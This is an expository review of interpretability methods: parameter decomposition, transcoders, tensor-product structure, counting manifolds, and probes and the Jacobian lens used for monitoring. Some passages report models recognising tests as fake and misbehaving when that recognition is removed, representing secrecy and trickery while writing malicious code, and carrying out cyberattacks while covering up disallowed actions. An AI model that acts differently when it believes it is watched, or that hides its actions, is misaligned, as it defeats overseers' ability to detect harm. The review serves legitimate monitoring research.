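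The stricter rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces is enough for a text about brackets, another is enough for a text about pronouns, and extra pieces do no harm, then the two sets together work for both texts. In principle, researchers could build up an account of the whole model this way.

However, requiring the pieces to add up to the original weights rules out some simple descriptions. Suppose a layer copies its two-dimensional input unchanged, and the inputs always lie along one of three directions 120 degrees apart. With three rank-one pieces, one per direction, a single active piece could copy each input. But the three pieces add up to 1.5 times the layer, and shrinking them to fix the sum would make each one too weak to copy its input alone. Parameter decomposition therefore has to treat the copying as one general mechanism, even if a researcher would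 rather have a separate unit for each direction.

That is reasonable for copying, but it may not be right everywhere. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* calls the underlying assumption parameter linearity, meaning that a network's mechanisms combine by addition in its weights. It roughly held in the networks studied there, but whether it holds in large models is an open question.

### What the pieces of a small model look like

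Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 stayed live, meaning their average importance wasn't negligible. On average, the model needed 205 subcomponents at each position, or between eight and nine per matrix.

How well these subcomponents reproduce the model depends on what happens to the others:

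| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Share of the model's training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The loss is lower when the supposedly unneeded subcomponents are set to random strengths than when they are removed, so some of them must be useful. With only the needed subcomponents, the model performs about as well as it did after 12% of its training. The figure is similar, at 10%, for the GPT-4 autoencoder with 16 million features, which replaced a single layer. This comparison is rough at best because the two models differ enormously in size.

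Many subcomponents have recognisable roles. In one test, a language model was given several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, and had to pick the odd one out. Subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

### Does a larger dictionary split the pieces?

Feature splitting is a common problem with learned dictionaries. As the dictionary grows, training replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones, so the number of units reflects the dictionary more than the network. VPD should resist this, because narrow copies of one mechanism interfere when several are active at once.

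To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times its usual number of subcomponents. The number that became important at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, with about the same sparsity and accuracy. By contrast, nearly all of the transcoders' features stayed active as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 32,000. An earlier result seemed to show the stochastic method splitting its pieces, but *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the researchers' announcement of VPD, attributes it to a mathematical bug.

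They also looked for splitting by comparing output vectors. Of the features in the small per-layer transcoder, 57% had more than one close match in the large one, compared with only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run when matched against the largest.

The second result is less convincing than it looks, because a piece that doesn't recur at all can't have several matches. When the researchers repeated VPD with different random seeds, the closest match for an output vector had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48, compared with 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders and 0.44 for transcoders trained on the model's final output. VPD thus finds a stable number of pieces but not the same pieces each time. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. This is plausible, but if they are right, it is harder to regard any one decomposition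 as the network's true list of parts.

### Comparison with transcoders

With each method's usual training, VPD has a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward layers at once, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder did. The ranking was the same whether they measured sparsity by active units per matrix, active units per layer or active parameters.

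But the usual training favours VPD in this test, because VPD is trained to match the model's final predictions, while a transcoder is trained to match the output of each layer. VPD was also trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for the transcoders.

The researchers therefore trained new transcoders on the final predictions. They had to choose what each transcoder reads: the residual stream as the original model computes it, or the stream as earlier transcoders have already altered it. The rise in loss depended heavily on whether training and testing matched:

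| Method | Rise in loss, tested on the original stream | Rise in loss, tested on the altered stream |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the original stream | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the altered stream | about 1.6 to 2.2 | as low as 0.32 |
| VPD | about 0.32 to 0.42 | about 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD loses its clear advantage in matched tests, where the best transcoders beat it. In mismatched tests the transcoders fail badly, apparently because they have learned to compensate for one another's errors. A faithful imitation of each layer would work in both settings, so their failure is evidence against transcoders trained this way. It is weaker evidence for VPD, because VPD's training already includes many mixtures of masked and unmasked matrices. A transcoder trained on both settings might also be more robust.

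### Attention behaviour that spans heads

An attention layer's query matrix is a stack of matrices, one per head. A VPD subcomponent covers the whole stack, so it can describe something that several heads do together. Pairs of query and key subcomponents split the attention score much as pairs of SAE features do.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent produce previous-token behaviour in several attention heads at once. One of these heads, in the model's second layer, gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. The two subcomponents together raise attention to nearby tokens and have little or negative effect at longer distances. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended to them, while removing any other query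 subcomponent had no visible effect.

The ablation matters because weights spread over the heads are weak evidence by themselves. A rank-one piece of the stacked matrix covers all the heads by default, and VPD's training does not reward confining it to one head.

The two subcomponents are also needed at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. *Linkpost interpreting language model parameters* acknowledges that VPD would struggle to separate circuits that are all in use at every position. What looks like one previous-token mechanism could therefore be several.

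The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text, at different distances in different heads. This could help the model close brackets or track whether the current text is inside a quotation.

A third example shows that a subcomponent can respond to a word without being needed there. One query subcomponent responds strongly to most verbs like "is" and "seems", but it is needed mainly when they come after "it", "there" or "here". Two key subcomponents respond to those three words, and the query has nothing to match unless at least one of them is active. This mechanism is crude, since a verb can also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

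### Circuits that look too small

To study single predictions, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents that the model needs to predict "her" after "The princess lost". A search without an adversary found a circuit of only six subcomponents. One of its two paths carries the information that "princess" is female, and the other detects a verb that a pronoun is likely to follow. The six alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the original model, and they also work for "The lady lost".

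The explanation with six subcomponents is short and readable, but the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 when an adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to weaken. The six promote "her" but don't suppress the parts of the model that promote other words. A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443.

A second case tests the claim on the original model. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. When the researchers removed the second layer's attention outputs from the full model, the probability fell to 0.015. They also removed these outputs from a circuit for this prediction, with all the subcomponents outside the circuit off. There the probability stayed near 1, which on its own would suggest that the layer doesn't matter.

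Most methods for finding circuits don't use an adversary, so many published circuits may be too small in the same way. Whether that makes them wrong depends on the question they are meant to answer. Six subcomponents are a reasonable account of what is enough to produce "her", but they don't explain well how the whole model arrives at it.

### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent is part of a mechanism, changing it should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a subcomponent that is important on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They replaced its output vector with the direction that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked without training on any examples and left ordinary colons mostly unaffected.

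They compared the edit with a conventional fine-tuning method, which trains a small low-rank change to the same matrix. After training on ten examples, this method did less damage to the tokens around emoticons than the manual edit did, but more damage to text in general. With 947 examples, it beat the manual edit on both measures. They chose an unusually favourable case, but they also used the first editing technique they tried. So far, manual editing seems most promising where labelled examples are scarce.

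An informal follow-up, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, reports an even smaller change. Fine-tuning a single number, the strength of one subcomponent related to German, destroyed the same model's ability to predict German text.

Other ways of splitting weights can also support edits. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ordered parts of the weights by how sharply the loss changes around them. Memorised examples tend to have sharper curvature, so this ordering helps separate memorisation from more general computation. They used it to suppress language models' recitation of memorised text without first labelling which texts were memorised.

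### Robustness, nonlinearities and simplicity

VPD's central claim is that unneeded subcomponents are removable in any combination, and it holds only against a weak adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the adversary more and more optimisation steps and measured how far the predictions moved from the original:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
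| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability could never have a divergence above 10.8. At 160 steps, the masked model does far worse than that, even though every subcomponent marked as fully needed is still on. Interference noise may explain part of this, but the adversary had to use the same masks for all 128 texts in the test, so a quirk of one text can't be the whole explanation. The researchers think much better robustness is achievable. They aren't sure how much is enough, and suggest requiring only that the decomposition be robust to the ablations people are likely to make in practice.

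VPD also leaves the nonlinear steps unexplained. A subcomponent of a feed-forward layer's first matrix affects a subcomponent of the second only through the neurons between them, so their connection is as hard to trace as a connection between SAE features. The circuit graphs summarise each connection as a single number for one prompt, and nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone.

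The interactions may be manageable. Unrelated circuits would corrupt each other's results if they interacted strongly, so training should discourage such interactions. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly measured how often two subcomponents drive the same neurons at the same time. Many of the strong interactions involved closely related subcomponents, or a few subcomponents that interacted with almost everything. The researchers call this evidence very preliminary, and the measurement doesn't account for whether an interaction affects the output.

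There is also no settled measure of simplicity. A rank-one matrix has a short description, but it can still take part in several unrelated computations, which is why VPD needs the frequency loss. Even with that loss, one subcomponent in the "princess" circuit responds to both female names and scientific text. And a short description of the weights in use is not the same as a short description of what the network computes with them.

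### Larger models

The researchers' announcement describes parameter decomposition as more or less ready for models that people care about, but the computation it requires is one obstacle. Based on its published dimensions, the importance network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training it took roughly twice as much computation as training the language model. This estimate excludes the runs with masked weights and the adversary's steps.

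One way to save computation is to decompose only the part of a model that handles certain inputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, do this by adding a large catch-all component for everything else. They extracted a submodel for CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, from a four-layer transformer using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition had required. In a 12-layer transformer, they removed and rewired memorised sequences with negligible side effects. This approach answers a specific question with less computation, but it does not give a complete account of the model because the catch-all component remains unexplained.

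*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against VPD at scale. Cao and colleagues applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three models and compared it with transcoders and their own method, ASPD. In ASPD, each rank-one piece of the matrix turns on and off together with a feature of the residual stream. The active pieces are trained to reproduce the matrix's output, and the features are trained to reproduce the residual stream.

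One test was the odd-one-out task, where guessing scores 0.20. In another, they removed the pieces with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen SAE feature, and measured how much more selective the change was than after removing random pieces:

| Test | Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out (chance is 0.20) | VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| | Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
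| | ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Selectivity of edits (random removal is 1) | VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| | Transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| | ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

VPD's pieces were barely interpretable in the two larger models, and removing them was no more selective than removing random pieces. Ignoring small importances made little difference, although it had helped a lot in the 67-million-parameter model. Adding a loss for the matrix's own output helped only slightly.

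Both tests favour the other two methods to some extent. VPD trains on the final predictions, so its training doesn't push its pieces to match SAE features of one matrix's output, which is what the editing test measures. Cao and colleagues also trained every method on two billion tokens, far fewer than VPD had in the small model, and VPD has several settings that usually need careful tuning. These points could explain a modest disadvantage, but chance-level odd-one-out scores are harder to explain this way.

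Cao and colleagues used ASPD to decompose all of GPT-2 small and found pieces for several known steps in the task about Mary and John. Removing one query piece and one key piece from the weights suppressed the attention pattern that the task relies on. But ASPD drops the requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework. The method that has worked best on large models so far therefore also imitates the network, and it too could match the outputs by different means. Cao and colleagues didn't test their pieces against an adversary.

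## Where general activation directions do better

Every unit that matches the architecture belongs to some component. A neuron belongs to one layer, an expert to one router, and a parameter subcomponent to one weight matrix. But a network can spread one variable of its algorithm over many heads, layers and tokens, and an accurate list of the network's components can still miss that variable.

### Words and their positions

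"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a network that simply added up one vector per word couldn't tell them apart. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks multiply a vector for each element (the filler) by a vector for its position (the role), then add up the results:

$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

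The operation $\otimes$ multiplies every coordinate of the filler by every coordinate of the role, which gives a matrix. $W$ and $b$ turn the sum of these matrices into an activation vector.

Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, $W$ and $b$, "cats chase dogs" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

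Each of the matrix's four entries mixes both nouns, so no single coordinate stores the subject. But the subject is easy to recover. Multiplying the matrix by the subject vector and halving the result gives (1, 2), which is "cats".

To test the idea, McCoy and colleagues trained a model of this form to imitate a network's activations, then ran the network on the imitations. In gpt-oss-20b, they replaced the activations in every layer for every token in the varying part of the prompt. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar, accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of gpt-oss-20b's original accuracy. This required assuming that each token's activation also holds fillers for all earlier tokens, with roles that suit the task, such as "adjective of the object".

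The researchers also edited single parts of the structure. For example, after the model reads "The economists stopped the polite tourists", an edit can make it respond as if the economists were polite. The edit subtracts the product of "polite" and its old role and adds the product of "polite" and its new one. Moving adjectives this way worked 98% of the time, and 31 kinds of edit worked 90.3% of the time on average. When the researchers edited only the activations at the word's own token, replacing a word still worked almost as well, but moving it worked much less often. This suggests that a word's identity is mostly stored at its own token, while its position in the structure is spread over many tokens.

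These results are a problem for SAEs as well as for neurons. An SAE could give "cats as subject" and "cats as object" separate features, but those features would not capture what the two have in common. To test whether networks reuse the parts, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations, such as the letter C in third place, when they trained the imitation. The imitation usually predicted the withheld combinations far better than chance, which it could not have done if the network used an unrelated vector for each combination. Arithmetic in gpt-oss-20b was an exception.

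The method describes the finished activations but not how the network produces them. McCoy and colleagues accept this, and compare their work to studying a complete feather instead of how feathers grow. Editing every layer at once also makes it hard to tell where the model uses the information. The formula adds up a separate contribution from each filler and has no term for combinations, such as the product of two numbers. If gpt-oss-20b computes part of 3 × −4 while it reads the problem, the imitation leaves out that step, even when the final answer is right.

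### A count stored on a curve

In text with a fixed line width, a language model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. It receives tokens instead of characters, so it must compute how many characters the current line contains and compare the total with the width of earlier lines. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

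Averaging the residual stream over many tokens for each character count from 1 to 150 produced points along a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of the variation among them. A learned dictionary had split the curve into ten overlapping features, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. Moving the activation to another count's place on the curve changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions substantially raised the loss only where the next token was a line break.

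A curve makes it possible to compare two counts with a dot product. As a simplified example, put the count $i$ on a circle at an angle of $2i$ degrees and the line width $k$ at $2k$ degrees. If an attention head's QK circuit rotates the count by a further 10 degrees, the score is

$$\cos\big(2^\circ\,(k-i-5)\big)$$

The score is highest, at 1, when five characters remain, and falls to 0.5 when 35 remain. If the model stored both numbers along a straight line, the score would be proportional to $ik$, which keeps growing instead of peaking at the end of the line of text. The circle's peak is broad, with a score of 0.98 when ten characters remain. The real curve's additional dimensions let the model distinguish nearby counts better.

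Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that rotate the count in this way, each with a different offset. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several together can.

Many heads also build the count together. Each important head in the first layer writes almost along a single direction, and only the sum of their outputs is curved. Five of these heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The count is a sensible unit for explaining line breaks, but no single head contains it. The ten dictionary features describe the count less conveniently because they cut one variable into pieces. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces and interactions a "complexity tax".

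This is good evidence that some units should cross component boundaries. Gurnee and colleagues identified the character count using general directions, but they needed the architecture's own operations to explain what happens to it. They used the QK circuits to find out how the model compares the count with the line width, and the OV circuits to find out how it builds the count. Describing a curve is also much easier when researchers already know which quantity varies along it, as they do with character counts.

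### Readouts for detection and monitoring

Many practical uses of interpretability don't require knowing the mechanism. For example, someone checking whether a model represents its input as a test needs a reliable signal, but doesn't need to know which neurons or heads produce it.

A linear probe is the simplest readout when labelled examples are available. It learns a direction $w$ and a threshold, then classifies an activation $x$ by whether $w\cdot x$ exceeds the threshold. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that SAEs don't beat simple probes on classification. This weakens the case for SAEs but supports using general directions, because a probe's direction can combine any coordinates of the residual stream. Neurons don't clearly do better, since trained classifiers usually beat them in Shone and Dunlap's safety tests. A probe's main drawback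 is that someone has to think of the concept first and label examples of it.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, needs no labels. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) to find words that a model is disposed to say, now or later in the text. They compute how a small change to the residual stream $x_\ell(t)$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would affect the final residual stream $x_{\text{final}}(s)$ at the same and later positions $s$, and average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

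$$J_\ell=\underset{\text{prompts},\ s\ge t}{\text{average}}\ \frac{\partial x_{\text{final}}(s)}{\partial x_\ell(t)},\qquad \text{token scores}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,x_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. The J-lens outputs a ranked list of tokens for any activation. An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to earlier layers, which works badly if the model represents things differently there. The J-lens corrects for this difference. Its derivatives pass through every later neuron and attention head, so it depends on the network's computation, but it compresses all of that computation into one matrix per layer.

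When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. During some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had not shown before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

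The researchers also used the lens to predict an effect of training. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the same situations without the interruption, and removing the new representations undid most of the improvement. Researchers can therefore use a readout to correctly predict the effect of an intervention without mapping a full circuit.

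The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, unless researchers extend it, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model. Averaging can also hide an effect that depends on context. If a direction raises a token's logit by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it changes the logit in every context.

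Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address a different weakness of the average, which is that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives. Their J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian $J_{\ell,c}$ to each cluster and combines them with learned weights:

$$J^{++}_\ell=\sum_c w_{\ell,c}\,J_{\ell,c}$$

The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also changes how the derivatives pass back through the network and filters out spurious tokens. It showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the work as preliminary. The lens still uses one matrix per layer, so it can't treat the same activation differently in different contexts.

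### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on decomposing models completely into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that over the past year the team had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and had also begun to study models at other levels of abstraction.

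Developers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, so developers increasingly have to monitor activations. AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

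These reasons concern what safety work needs now, and don't show that full decomposition is impossible or that general directions describe the computation more faithfully. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress by experiment (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Since two leading teams have made the same choice, it is reasonable to infer that complete explanations won't arrive soon enough for their immediate needs.

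### What a good readout leaves out

A probe can predict a quantity accurately without revealing how the model represents it. In the line-breaking study, a linear probe predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the model stores the count along a curve, and the head that detects the end of a line of text couldn't work without that curve. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried probing and swapping activations without looking at a graph of the model's features, and made little progress. They later realised that they had been training probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly.

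A direction that reads out a concept accurately can also be a bad direction to edit along. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $x_1=z+n$ and $x_2=n$, where $z$ is the concept of interest and $n$ is something unrelated. The probe $x_1-x_2$ recovers $z$ perfectly, but adding its direction, (1, −1), to the activation raises $z$ by 2 and lowers $n$ by 1. The edit that raises $z$ alone is (1, 0), which can't be inferred from the probe's accuracy. Choosing the right edit requires knowing how the network writes the two quantities or how later layers read them.

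Information about later layers seems to help in practice. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

Neurons can help with a related problem, in which a model's answers suggest that an edit worked when it didn't. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and comparing neurons before and after that training helped show how they hid it.

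A readout that points investigators to the right place may be enough for monitoring. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, accepts the paper's main claims and calls the J-lens "useful (but limited)" for investigating models, for example to generate hypotheses about odd behaviour. Other experiments can then test those hypotheses. Relying on the readout alone to declare a model safe is riskier, because a word could be missing even when the concept is present, either because the concept takes several tokens to express or because the averaging removed it.

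### Comparing models with different architectures

Units tied to an architecture are hard to compare across models. Recurrent networks have no attention heads, dense models have no experts, and even in two models with the same design, neurons with the same index need not correspond. A description that doesn't mention components therefore seems to have an advantage for judging whether two models solve a problem in the same way.

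The best evidence for this comes from McCoy and colleagues, who trained four kinds of network, including a recurrent network and two transformers, to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. Filler-role structures using positions counted from both ends of the list reproduced the networks' behaviour with an average accuracy of at least 97.3% for every combination of network and task. The same kind of structure also fitted the activations of seven large language models at the full stop after a list or sentence.

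This comparison is still fairly coarse, because McCoy and colleagues fitted new filler and role vectors to each network. They showed that the networks share a form, but not that they share directions. The form is also broad, since all the major proposals for encoding symbols in vectors are special cases of it.

Another result suggests that the imitations may hide differences between models. A decoder trained to reconstruct complex sentences from the middle layer of gpt-oss-20b got 71% exactly right from the model's own activations and 96% from the imitations. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model contains an imperfect version of the structure and that the imitation removes the noise. If they are right, the imitation differs from the model, as a circuit with a faithfulness score above 1 does. Two models could have similar imitations and differ mainly in what the imitations leave out.

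Results about one model's general directions may not carry over to another model either. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats the line-breaking task on open models and finds that size alone doesn't determine how well a model performs. A model that is bad at the task may have no counting curve to compare.

Architectural units are easier to compare when one model comes from another. Fine-tuning keeps the neurons in place, so Shone and Dunlap could compare each neuron with its earlier version, whereas two separately trained SAEs may divide even the same activations differently. The J-lens avoids part of that problem because each of its directions is named after a token. Anthropic's researchers used it to compare a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. After that training, reactions such as empathy and safety concerns appeared while the model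 was still reading the user's message. In principle, one could also match the directions of unrelated models by name, at least for words that are single tokens in both. But a matching name only means that both directions promote the same word, and the models may still use them differently.
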